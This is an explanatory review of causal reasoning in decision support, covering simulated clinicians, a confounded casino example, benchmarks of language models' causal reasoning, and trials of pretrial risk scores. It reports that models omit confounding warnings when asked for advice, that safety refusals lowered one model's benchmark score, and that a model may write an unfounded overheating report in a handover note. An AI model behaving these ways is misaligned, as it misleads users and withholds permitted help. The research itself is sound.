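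Nyberg and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each set of beliefs, each with a new training set of 1,000 patients, a newly trained model and a new patient. To make the calculations feasible, they proved that two extra variables can stand in for the clinician's uncertainty about all 1,000 patients. Predictions corrected wrong beliefs about the drug across a wide range, but when the clinician had certain wrong beliefs about past treatment, having a prediction led to worse outcomes than having none. Wrong beliefs about the patients' outcomes changed decisions only when they were very extreme. Using up to 32 patient characteristics made almost no difference. When the researchers gave the predictive model the wrong form, even a moderately wrong belief about patients' weights could do harm.

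A surprising prediction is harder for the clinician to interpret. Suppose she expected 6 to 12 months for treated patients and sees a prediction of two months. Some of the training patients may have gone untreated, in which case treatment may still help this one, or the treatment may work less well than she thought. She cannot tell which from the prediction alone, and the simulated agent ends up giving some weight to both explanations.

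To remove the harm in the bottom row, the simulated clinician needs to know what treatment the training patients received. Better calibration would not help, because the model's prediction is already right. Better reasoning would not help either, because she already reasons perfectly from what she believes.

No one knows how often this happens. The simulations used synthetic data, linear equations and a single prediction per clinician, and real clinicians don't carry out Bayesian updates. Some will ignore a surprising score and others will follow it. Nyberg and colleagues propose an audit in which a hospital asks future users what they believe about past treatment, simulates their decisions with and without the system, and retrains those whose patients would do worse with it. They acknowledge that someone would first have to validate the audit on people.

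### When the first inclination is evidence

Operators act on the noise that no sensor picked up, and this distorts the plant's log. It also means that what an operator was about to do is a clue to whether there was a noise. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) uses an invented casino to show how much such a clue can help.

The casino has two slot machines, whose lights blink half the time. Half the gamblers are drunk. The casino has learned how drink and lights together affect people's choices, and it has built machines that detect both and set their payouts accordingly. The four situations below are equally common.

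| Situation | Machine the gambler is inclined to play | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, lights blinking | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, lights off | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, lights blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who choose their own machine win 15% of the time on either one. To check that the casino meets the legal minimum payout of 30%, state inspectors assign gamblers to machines at random and find a win rate of exactly 30% on each. The win rates in the records and the experiment differ, but both sets of results suggest that it makes no difference which machine a gambler picks.

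A gambler's inclination predicts which machine would pay out more often. Someone about to play machine 1 must be in the first or last row, and would win 15% of the time on machine 1 but 45% on machine 2. For someone about to play machine 2, the figures are reversed. Every gambler should therefore switch machines, and can do so without knowing that drink or lights matter.

Bareinboim and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing the action with the best expected result among cases with the same inclination. They compared three learning algorithms over 1,000 plays, repeating the simulation 1,000 times. An ordinary algorithm, which tries both machines and favours the one that seems to pay better, won about 150 fewer times than the best possible player, the gap between winning 30% and 45% of plays. Asking gamblers what they were about to do, and giving the algorithm the answer as an extra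 input, cut the shortfall to 11 wins, which was most of the gain. A version that also started from the records of gamblers' free choices fell short by only about 1. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, those records supply the payouts for following an inclination, so the algorithm has to learn only the payouts for going against it.

The example does not depend on the ties between the machines. In another version, machine 1 wins more often in the records, by 40% to 15%, while machine 2 wins slightly more often in an experiment, by 37.5% to 35%. Going against one's inclination wins 45% of the time, which is better than following the records or the experiment.

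### Preferences as ordinary data

Bareinboim and colleagues describe their rule in counterfactual terms, as a gambler asking what would happen if she did not do what she is about to do. Dawid, who thinks decisions can be made without counterfactuals, reaches the same calculation by different reasoning. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) treat the preferred treatment as a fact about the patient that exists before treatment, like her age. A doctor who can learn this fact should use it like any other.

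Trials often don't record what patients would have chosen. Dawid and Senn show that a trial can be combined with ordinary records to fill the gap, provided that in ordinary practice people get the treatment they prefer, and that a treatment works equally well for a given kind of patient whether she chose it or someone assigned it. For patients who would decline treatment,

recovery if treated = (recovery if everyone is treated − share of all patients who choose treatment and recover) ÷ share who decline.

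The casino's 45% is calculated the same way. For gamblers inclined to play machine 1, the chance of winning on machine 2 is (30% − 7.5%) ÷ 50%.

They apply this to an invented example from Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl. In a trial, 49% of each sex recover with treatment and 21% without it. In ordinary practice, 70% of each sex choose treatment, but 40% of women and 70% of men recover.

| Recovery rate | Women | Men |
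|---|---|---|
| Would choose treatment, and get it | 27% | 70% |
| Would choose treatment, but don't get it | 0% | 0% |
| Would decline treatment, but get it | 100% | 0% |
| Would decline treatment, and don't get it | 70% | 70% |
| Everyone gets treatment | 49% | 49% |
| Everyone gets what they prefer | 40% | 70% |

A system that relied on the trial would recommend treatment to everybody. That is the best rule for the women, but the men would do 21 percentage points worse than if they chose for themselves. A person's inclination is therefore evidence to weigh, since it is not always right to follow it or to override it. The gamblers should go against their inclination, the men should follow theirs, and the women should all accept treatment.

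The zeros and the 100% make this example unrealistically neat, and Dawid and Senn doubt that the method will often work on real data. It requires the trial and the records to cover similar people with the same mix of preferences. Dawid and Senn cite TARGET, an arthritis study whose two parts had nearly identical designs but whose patients still differed in important ways between the parts. The assumptions can be partly checked. The recovery rate when everyone gets a treatment can't be lower than the share of all patients who choose it and recover, so if it is lower by more than chance allows, an assumption has failed.

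Dawid and Senn object mainly to Mueller and Pearl's use of such numbers to estimate how many people a treatment would help and how many it would harm. Among the men, it would help 49% and harm 21%. A doctor who gave harm three times the weight of benefit would withhold treatment from a man whose treatment preference she didn't know. If she did this for all such men, 21% would recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided". *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) replies that giving extra weight to harm is a coherent preference, and that statisticians should not tell decision-makers what to value. That is a fair reply, but a doctor with that preference should know that it would mean 28 fewer recoveries per 100 men. In this example, she could avoid the dilemma by asking each man which treatment he would choose.

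A plant could collect the same information by having the operator enter her planned load before the display shows any advice. A plan she makes after seeing the advice partly reflects it. Learning what happens when she departs from her plan is harder. Bareinboim and colleagues would interrupt people just before they act and randomise the action among those with the same intention. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this approach to sequences of decisions. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical. The same objection applies at the plant, where an operator who hears grinding and wants to reduce load should not have that decision randomised. But the plant can still log her plan, and a supervisor can look into shifts where experienced operators keep disagreeing with the system.

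### What a recommendation should state

On a hot shift, the display should show the operator the risk for each action, 30% at reduced load and 50% at full load. The plant's temperature-only model would instead show 34%, which is not the risk under either action. The 2-Step Agent shows why she also needs to know which cases the figures come from and what people did in them. The salary experiments suggest that she should see what kind of evidence supports the claimed effect, because without this she may treat any explanation as causal.

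An operator also needs to know what the records left out. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) notes that decision-makers often don't clearly understand what information an algorithm has. An operator who doesn't know that the figures already allow for temperature may adjust for the heat a second time. If she wrongly assumes that they also allow for noise, she may ignore a grinding sound.

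| What to state | For a hot shift at the plant | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| The action assumed | 30% risk of a trip if you reduce load | None in these studies |
| The alternative | 50% risk if you stay at full load | None in these studies |
| The population | 500 hot shifts on this unit; crews reduced load on 400 | Simulated users only (Nyberg and colleagues) |
| The evidence for the effect | Comparison of logged shifts at the same temperature; no experiment | A general warning about correlation weakened causal misreadings (Tešić and Hahn) |
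| What went unrecorded | Noise and vibration | The 2022 study examined prompts to reflect on missing information |

Cox (2021), in *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions*, would add to a recommendation why the action makes a good outcome more likely, and what its risks are. At the plant, reducing load might work by lowering pressure, and the risk might be that a second unit has to take over the load. An operator who knows the reason can notice when it doesn't apply, for example because the pressure is already low. Cox's argument is conceptual, and he offers no experiment with users.

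The evidence in the last column is limited even where it exists. Tešić and Hahn's note warned people against a false conclusion but did not give them an effect estimate and its source. A plant could test the full display by showing it to operators and asking how likely a trip is at each load, and whether the figures account for a noise they have just heard. The second question matters because, as *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* argues, designers need to check what people wrongly infer from an explanation as well as whether they understand it. Even if operators answered well, a field trial would be needed to find out whether they make better decisions.

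An operator facing an alarm may have only seconds to read. The screen has to show the two risks, each with its action, because they change from shift to shift. The population and the evidence change rarely, so training can cover them, as long as the plant repeats it whenever it retrains the model. For the unrecorded factors, a short prompt such as "Any unusual noise?" would probably help more than a list of missing variables, and the plant could log the answer.

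## Language models and software agents as advisers

An operator can paste the plant's log into a chatbot and ask whether to reduce load. The chatbot runs on a language model, which developers train mostly to predict the next piece of recorded text, so it might have learned only what people usually write after seeing a similar log.

Weisenthal describes this problem in medicine. A model that imitates clinicians' notes learns which treatment a clinician would probably choose. Suppose the clinicians in a community prescribe statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, based only on cholesterol levels. A perfect imitator would do the same regardless of how many patients later had heart attacks, so its advice would be only as good as the evidence those clinicians had used.

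To advise on load, a model needs to know the relevant causal facts, reason correctly from any causal graph it is given, and notice when the user's data are confounded. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Recalling causal facts

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that early tests of everyday causal knowledge, including one from 2011, could not distinguish knowledge from reasoning. A model may answer correctly because it has seen similar sentences. In 2023 Matej Zečević and three co-workers suggested that language models might be "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements from their training text but cannot work out new ones.

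A language model can give good advice about a well-studied question by repeating published findings. Reports of the vitamin D trials are public, for example, so a model can repeat their result without analysing any data. It would have more trouble with a new question. The CausalProbe-2024 benchmark based its questions on news articles that the models had not seen in training. According to *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026), even the best models of the time did significantly worse on these questions.

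Recent benchmarks mostly try to exclude recall, so there are few new scores for recall itself. *CausalFlip* (2026) argues that models can do well on older tests by relying on associations between words. *METER* (2026) removed questions that models could answer without reading the accompanying text. On the remaining questions, irrelevant details easily distracted the models, and on the harder levels their answers often departed from the text.

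Facts that a language model recalls can also be wrong because the literature overstates them. University of Pennsylvania researchers used language models to check almost 200,000 social science articles. *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* (Annenberg School for Communication, 2026) reports that 46% of the articles used causal language, although the study concerned cross-sectional research, which observes people at a single point in time. When the researchers asked models to simplify findings or explain their practical implications, the models often made correlations sound even more causal. Other prompts produced summaries with fewer causal overstatements than the papers' own abstracts.

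### Reasoning from a stated graph

In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a program that generates questions about seeing, doing and imagining. Each question describes a causal graph in words, gives some probabilities and has a yes-or-no answer. A question about the plant might describe heat affecting both load and trips, and load affecting trips, then give the trip rates and end with "Does reducing load make a trip more likely?" Early models did slightly better than guessing. Clarke and colleagues found that current models trained to reason step by step regularly score over 90%.

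They doubt that these scores show causal reasoning, because the program builds its questions from templates that reveal the answers. For many questions about an action's effect, a model only has to compare the first two probabilities and check whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". At the plant, a model using the same shortcut would compare the 25% trip rate on reduced-load shifts with the 18% on the others, and conclude that reducing load causes trips. A model could therefore score well on these questions by treating an observed difference as the effect of an action.

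| Test by Clarke and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|
| A simple classifier that used only surface features of the questions | 87% correct |
| Four open models with little or no likely exposure to CLadder | 52% to 64% correct |
| The same four after training on 16,000 CLadder questions | Over 94% correct |
| Five leading models, with the graph and background removed | 0.6 to 4.2 points worse than before |
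| Leading models, with probabilities needed for the answer removed | Still 11 to 21 points better than guessing |
| Leading models on CounterBench, a similar test from another team | 49% to 52% correct |

The results with missing probabilities are the most damaging, since nobody could calculate those answers. The small loss from removing the graph is less clear evidence, because a good reasoner might assume the most likely graph. CounterBench is also hard to interpret. The simple classifier, trained only on CLadder, scored 79% on it, so CounterBench must have surface patterns too. Oddly, every leading model scored close to 50%, perhaps partly because of the test's wording.

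*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models on newly generated problems. Each problem has a table of data, a question and a story that implies a causal graph, and the model can write code to analyse the data. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The soil's permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both irrigation and erosion.

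All twelve models worked out the graphs almost perfectly. They differed much more in judging whether the graph and data were enough to determine an effect. The table gives scores on questions that have a correct answer, which was sometimes "cannot be determined".

| Model | Ordinary exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 85% |
| GLM 5.3 | 73% | 73% |
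| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 65% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59% | 47% |

(Safety refusals affected Claude Fable 5.1's results on the ordinary exam.)

These results make it hard to argue that all current models are parrots, since the stories and data were new. But the generator is public, so Clarke and colleagues' criticism may eventually apply to it too. Once developers train models on its output, the models could learn its patterns even without seeing a particular exam.

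### Noticing that the data are confounded

In the irrigation problem, the missing variable appears in the story. Users often don't know which variable is missing, so an adviser has to recognise that a correlation may not support the action they have in mind.

Corr2Cause, another 2023 benchmark by Jin and colleagues, tested a formal version of this skill. Models were told which variables were correlated and had to judge whether a causal claim followed. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* reports that 17 language models did little better than guessing. Models with extra training on such questions scored highly, but not after the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the text.

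Newer models still answer questions about effects that can't be determined. Leban and colleagues found that some models correctly answered nearly every question where the effect could be determined, but declined to answer only about half of the questions where it couldn't. The most common reasoning error was concluding that the graph determined an effect when it did not, usually because the model relied on an instrumental variable. The subsidy is an instrumental variable because it changes erosion only through irrigation, but it does not determine the average effect of irrigation without further assumptions.

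The models were also overconfident, in that their 95% ranges contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In three-quarters of the misses, the range was centred in about the right place but was too narrow. An operator therefore has more reason to doubt the stated margin of error than the estimate.

The wording of a request can matter more than the choice of model. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models six short business scenarios, each with a correlation that did not establish a cause. In one, a company adopted AI and changed its workflows at the same time, and its staff then wrote reports 40% faster. Half the prompts asked for an academic examination "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the other half asked for advice on a management decision. The table shows how often the models named a specific problem such as a confounder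 or reverse causation.

| Model | Academic request | Request for advice | After a prompt to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Okumura followed each piece of advice with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The models could evidently recognize confounding but usually didn't mention it when asked for a recommendation. When the request for advice was "How should we judge this?", 34 of the 40 answers mentioned a specific problem. The other five requests assumed that the company would act and asked for a proposal or a way to explain it. Only 1 of the 200 answers to those requests mentioned a specific problem.

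The size of the gap is probably specific to this design. The academic request told the models to think about causes, which is a strong hint. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the answers, including its own, and Okumura checked only 50 by hand. Every scenario had weak evidence, so a model that always warns about confounding, even when the evidence comes from a randomised trial, would have received full marks. Wording can also affect the conclusions themselves. According to Clarke and colleagues, *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a benchmark of statistical pitfalls, found that models' conclusions changed with the names of the variables.

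Even so, the operator can ask a chatbot to reconsider in one sentence. Doing so may matter more than the choice of model, because people tend to read causes into explanations that contain none. She should also tell the chatbot how the crews chose the load and what the log leaves out, since the model can't account for a noise that nobody recorded.

### What passive training can teach

A language model learns from text without acting on the world, but it can still learn the results of other people's interventions by reading trial reports. The hierarchy theorem limits what a model can learn from records of ordinary practice, but its training text also includes reports of experiments and explanations of how things work. However, the model cannot learn from this text why crews at a particular plant reduced load on a particular night.

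Passive training can also teach a model how to discover causal links by experimenting. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained software agents to imitate an expert who first experimented to see which variables affected which, then used the results to reach a goal. The agents never acted during training. When they could act in a test, they discovered and used causal links that had not appeared in the training data. They had learned to experiment first, a strategy that works even when the causal links change.

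In more complex tasks, explanations in ordinary language helped agents learn such strategies, even when two features always occurred together in the training data and the data alone were not enough to tell which one mattered. Language models also learned to experiment in new situations from a few worked examples with explanations. Lampinen and colleagues caution that active learning can be much more effective, and that their environments relied on simplifying assumptions. Whether agents could learn these strategies passively in more realistic settings remained open.

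In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well current models experiment. In each simulated problem, the output of a system such as a greenhouse or data centre has fallen. An agent can choose from about 25 controls and has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix. The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so knowing about real greenhouses helps little. They accepted an answer only if the fix achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the agent gave a mostly correct account of the causes.

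GPT-6 Astra solved 43% of the problems, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models solved less than 4%. On a separate set of questions that told the agents which effect to measure, nine of 17 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached at least 96%. Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore answer a well-defined causal question, but it seldom identified the right questions on its own.

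The GPT-6 models usually tested the right controls in the right direction, but they tried a working dose or combination in only about half of their investigations. Agents that did try one recommended it 95% of the time. When the fault had two independent causes, no model fixed more than 6% of the systems.

A simple program did almost as well as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, finding a working fix in 51% of the problems compared with the agent's 53%. The program ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome, then tested them. The correlations were often misleading, but the program used them only to decide what to test first.

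Some agents also did worse because they kept poor records. Normally they saw only their latest result and their own notes. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra its full history, its success rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%. Differences of this size could be due to chance, since GPT-6.1 Sol's rate on the same problems varied from 22% to 43% between runs.

### When good decisions imply a causal model

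Benchmarks test for causal knowledge with questions, but it can also be inferred from decisions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that decides well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. If the agent's decisions are always the best possible, the model is exact. The changes are interventions on the environment's variables, including random mixtures of them, and the agent knows which change has taken place.

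In the proof, we infer probabilities from the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a program decides whether to put a repair crew on standby, which is worthwhile if the risk of a trip is above 20%. We can't look inside the program, but we can tell it about changes at the plant and watch what it decides.

1. We tell it that someone has set the equipment to hot and the load to full.
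2. We add that an override will prevent any trip on a randomly chosen share of shifts, and gradually increase that share.
3. The program stops calling the crew when the share reaches 60%.
4. At that point the remaining risk must be 20%, so the trip rate without the override is 20% ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 50%.

Repeating this for other settings of heat and load gives the trip rate under each intervention, and comparing these rates shows which variables affect which. The program must therefore contain this information in some form, even if nobody gave it a causal graph.

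The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine how well it turns out. Calling a crew meets this condition because, like carrying an umbrella, it doesn't change the risk. Reducing load does not meet it.
- The best decision must depend on the environment. A program that should always call the crew would reveal nothing.
- The agent must do well under interventions on all the relevant variables, not just under the few changes that happen to occur in a test.

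There may also be rare exceptions in which probabilities cancel out exactly, as with the hierarchy theorem. A later paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), covers agents whose actions do change their environment. It proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of many-step goals must have learned to predict the results of its actions. But it assumes that the agent can observe the environment fully, so the result does not apply to the plant with unrecorded heat.

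Neither theorem shows that any existing language model has a causal model of anything. Someone would first have to show that the language model decides well under all the required changes, and a high average benchmark score is far from enough to show that. The 2024 result also implies that an agent can be robust only by luck if its training data and built-in assumptions don't determine the causal model. An agent trained only on the plant's log would be in this position.

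### Actions mistaken for evidence

A model trained to continue records can make a further mistake when it starts acting. After generating an action and adding it to the record, it can treat the action as evidence about the world, as it would if a person had chosen it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) calls this mistake a delusion.

Suppose the plant's operators reset the load every hour. They can see the temperature, which stays the same for the whole shift, but the log records only their choices. They reduce the load 80% of the time when the equipment is hot and 20% of the time when it is normal. A reduced load in this log is therefore good evidence that the equipment was hot.

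A model trained on the log takes over and chooses each hour's load by generating a likely next entry. It has no access to the temperature, so its first choice is no better than chance. Suppose the model happens to reduce the load.

| Hours in a row that the model has reduced load | Chance of hot equipment, counting its own choices as evidence | Correct chance | Chance that it reduces load next hour |
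|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| 2 | 94% | 50% | 76% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% | 79% |

After three hours the model assigns a probability close to 1 to the equipment being hot, although it has received no new information about the equipment. If the model also writes the handover note, it may report overheating, and the next crew may act on that report.

The remedy is to treat each action as an intervention once the model has generated it. The estimated chance that the equipment is hot then stays at 50% until an effect of the action is observed. If the equipment trips at reduced load, for example, the estimate rises to 86%, because hot equipment trips 30% of the time at that load and normal equipment trips 5% of the time. The estimate would be 96% if the model's own choice of action were also counted as evidence.

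This remedy requires a causal model. Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to train the correct behaviour. During training, the model chooses the actions, and a teacher who knows the hidden facts shows what it should have done. The model learns to predict observations from what happened, and actions from what the teacher would have done.

In the casino example, a gambler's inclination was useful evidence because drink and blinking lights had influenced it. The equipment's temperature did not influence the model's choice, so that choice was not useful evidence in the same way.

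The error arises only if there is a hidden factor of this kind. Ortega and colleagues think it would make little difference in many fields, but they do not estimate how often it affects today's chatbots. Lampinen and colleagues expect models to develop more robust causal strategies with further training in an active setting, which may reduce the problem.

### Checking an effect before acting

Many agents now act through tools, writing commands that other software carries out. Existing safeguards can check a command's format, the agent's permission to give it, and the state the system will be in afterwards. A command to reduce load could pass all these checks and lower the load as predicted, but the checks would not show whether reducing the load would lead to fewer trips.

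Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, proposes a check on the effect itself. Someone first commits to a causal graph. The checker then works out whether the graph and the logged data determine the action's effect, and gives one of four verdicts:

- **Execute** if they do, the benefit is above a threshold even at the low end of its statistical range, and the cost is acceptable.
- **Reject** if they do, but the benefit might be too small or the cost is too high.
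- **Experiment** if they don't, but the action is cheap and reversible.
- **Abstain** if they don't, and the action is costly or irreversible.

With each approval, the checker records the graph, the assumptions, the estimate and the data it used, so that an auditor can check the decision later. Applied to the invented plant's 1,000 shifts, with a threshold of zero, the method would give these results:

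| Committed graph | Proposed action | Estimated benefit | Low end of the range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat affects load and trips, and the log records it | Reduce load | 12.5 fewer trips per 100 shifts | 7.5 fewer | Execute |
| Something unrecorded affects load and trips | Reduce load | Cannot be determined | None | Experiment, if cheap and reversible |
| Nothing affects both load and trips (wrong) | Keep load full | 7 fewer trips per 100 shifts | 2.7 fewer | Execute |

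In the last row, the checker would approve an action that really causes 12.5 more trips per 100 shifts. Rovai proves that the chance of executing a harmful action is at most 5% per decision, provided the graph is correct and certain other assumptions hold.

Rovai tested the method on 1,890 simulated actions, such as restarting a service or adding an index to a database. About half were harmful. Rovai gave the language models in the table the same graph and a summary of the data, and told them to reason step by step and approve an action only if the low end of the range was zero or higher.

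| Method | Harmful actions executed, mild confounding | Correct decisions, mild | Harmful actions executed, strong confounding | Correct decisions, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the format only | 50.3% | 49.7% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| A policy gate that ignores the graph | 0% | 100% | 28.3% | 24.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 76.2% | 1.0% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.2% | 79.7% | 0% | 65.2% |
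| CIVeX | 0% | 79.9% | 0% | 84.9% |
| CIVeX without experiments | 0% | 71.0% | 0% | 45.5% |

(Harmful actions executed are a share of all actions tested.)

CIVeX executed no harmful actions, but under mild confounding its caution led it to miss about two-fifths of the beneficial ones, while the simpler gate made no mistakes. Under strong confounding, which Rovai designed to make harmful actions look beneficial and beneficial ones look harmful, the simpler gate did worse than chance.

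The bottom row shows how much CIVeX depends on experiments. It never acted under strong confounding when it couldn't run them. When it could, it received a perfect randomised trial for each uncertain action with almost no downside, whereas a real agent would have to run that trial on a working database or plant. Claude Opus 4.7 came close to CIVeX under mild confounding and took no harmful actions under strong confounding, but it often abstained where CIVeX would have experimented. Rovai tested only two language models, both since superseded, so newer ones might do better.

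Rovai also tested the method with inaccurate graphs, and it still executed no harmful actions. But those graphs erred on the side of caution by treating recorded confounders as hidden. The test didn't cover the opposite error, a confounder missing from the graph altogether, which is the error in the plant's last row.

The graph therefore has to be right, and Rovai suggests that experts draw it up, check it against experiments and review it when the data change. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that language models should not decide which causal relations a graph contains. Their answers depend heavily on the prompt and the quality of the text, and giving them observational data does not reliably help. According to the paper, they may be used to speed up an algorithm's search for a graph, as long as they don't influence which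 causal relations it accepts.

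## Testing decision support by its effects, and what the rules require

An organisation that doubts the causal graph behind a recommendation can test what the recommendation does. For example, the plant could compare how often its equipment trips when operators have the system and when they don't.

Raji and colleagues describe introducing a score as a policy change, and point out that a score can affect outcomes only by changing what people decide. A good test therefore measures both decisions and outcomes. If operators ignore the system, the plant should look at the display, the training or the quality of the advice. If they follow its advice and the equipment trips as often as before, the recommended action probably doesn't work.

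### Running the system silently

The easiest test on live cases is a silent trial, in which the system produces output that nobody making decisions sees. In *AI as an intervention*, Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) recommend this step and cite a model that predicted obstructive hydronephrosis, a kidney condition, in infants. Its silent trial showed that the model had become less accurate, because the patients' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys and the image formats differed from those in the earlier data.

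A silent trial can also show how many alerts staff would have to handle. Joshi and colleagues discuss models that look for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are cheap and common. Only an echocardiogram, an expensive ultrasound scan, can confirm the disease, so developers train and test these models on patients who had both. Suppose such a model flags 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it.

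| | Patients whose doctor ordered a scan | Everyone with an ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease, per 1,000 | 300 | 30 |
| Correct flags | 240 | 24 |
| False flags | 70 | 97 |
| Flags that are correct | 77% | 20% |

These figures are invented, but they show why a hospital shouldn't expect the first column's results if it runs the model on everyone. A silent trial would show that the model raises 121 flags per 1,000 patients. To learn how many are correct, the hospital would also have to scan some patients whose doctors had not asked for a scan.

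In a silent trial, nobody sees the system's output, so the output can't change the outcomes that developers use to check it. This also means the trial can't show whether the system helps. The results still reflect existing practice, as they do in tests on held-out records.

A silent trial exposes nobody to bad advice. However, the system may flag a patient whose illness the staff have missed, so the hospital needs to decide in advance whether someone will review the flags and act on them.

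### Estimating the effect from past data

Joshi and colleagues also want developers to use off-policy evaluation to estimate a system's effect from existing records before running a trial. The earlier warnings about confounders and overlap also apply to this method. Decision support is even harder to evaluate this way because none of the operators in the records had seen the system's advice.

Based on the plant's log, reducing load on every shift would lead to 175 trips per 1,000 shifts, compared with 215 under the operators' present practice. If the operators accepted the new advice on only half the shifts where they would otherwise have left the load alone, there would be 195 trips, half the expected reduction.

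If some people already use a system, an analyst can try to compare cases with and without it. A risk score makes this difficult because it usually follows a fixed formula, so two cases with the same recorded features get the same score. One option is a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above an alert threshold with cases just below it. If the alarm sounds at 90 degrees, shifts at 89 and 91 degrees should be nearly alike except for the alarm. Raji and colleagues note that this design measures the effect only at the threshold. At the plant, it would provide little evidence of the alarm's effect at 120 degrees, where it may matter most.

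Comparing outcomes before and after adopting a system covers more cases, but other things may change too. Mecklenburg County in North Carolina adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk score, in 2014. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release* reports on a study of more than 60,000 cases in the county. Courts used money bail less and released more people on their own recognizance, with no increase in missed court dates or new crime. But the county also trained its judges and magistrates and changed related policies, so the study can't show how much the score contributed. Arnold Ventures funded the score's development, which is another reason to want a stricter test.

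### Randomising who gets the system

Randomisation deals with these problems by making the groups with and without the system alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. An organisation can randomise cases, operators or whole sites.

| Unit | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Compares the same operators with and without the system, so needs the fewest cases | Operators may apply what they learn from the system to cases without it |
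| Operator | Keeps one person's experience with the system out of the comparison group | Operators differ in skill, so the test needs many of them |
| Site | Includes changes to staffing and routines | Cases at one site resemble each other, so each adds less information |

Correlation between outcomes at the same site can severely reduce a trial's precision. If each site contributes *m* cases and the correlation is ρ, then *n* cases carry as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 250 shifts at each of four sites and a correlation of just 0.02, the trial's 1,000 shifts give the same precision as about 167 independent ones.

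Trials also need to be larger to detect smaller effects. Suppose the plant randomises by shift and wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 3,100 shifts to detect a fall in the trip rate from 21.5% to 17.5%. If operators accept only half the new advice and the rate falls only to 19.5%, it would need about 12,800 shifts. One unit running three shifts a day would take nearly 12 years to complete that larger trial, while ten units would take about 14 months.

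The usual ethical objection to a trial, that it withholds a helpful system from half the cases, is weak when nobody knows whether the system helps. Giving the system to everyone would also expose more people to any harm it does. The objection becomes stronger as evidence of a benefit accumulates, which is a reason to agree in advance on when the trial should stop.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes the limits of even a good trial. A trial can show that a system improves an outcome without anyone understanding how the model works. But a trial showing that doctors save time by using summaries written by a language model does not show that the summaries keep everything clinically important. A trial of AI-assisted diagnosis also tests the model together with particular clinicians and a particular workflow, so another hospital may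 not get the same benefit if the original one relied on specialists to correct the model's errors.

### Judges with and without a risk score

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the same pretrial score that Mecklenburg County had adopted. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

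At a first hearing, the judge (in Dane County, a court commissioner) chooses between two main forms of release. A signature bond is a promise to return to court and requires no payment. With cash bail, the arrested person must deposit money to get out of jail. The PSA uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to score from 1 to 6 the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime. It also flags a high risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these results with local policies to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, and the judge may ignore the recommendation.

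Court staff calculated the scores in every case. If the case number ended in an even digit, they gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the supporting information. Otherwise the judge decided without the printout. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and prosecutors could not see or manipulate the numbers. Judges in both groups also had a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family, which the scores did not include.

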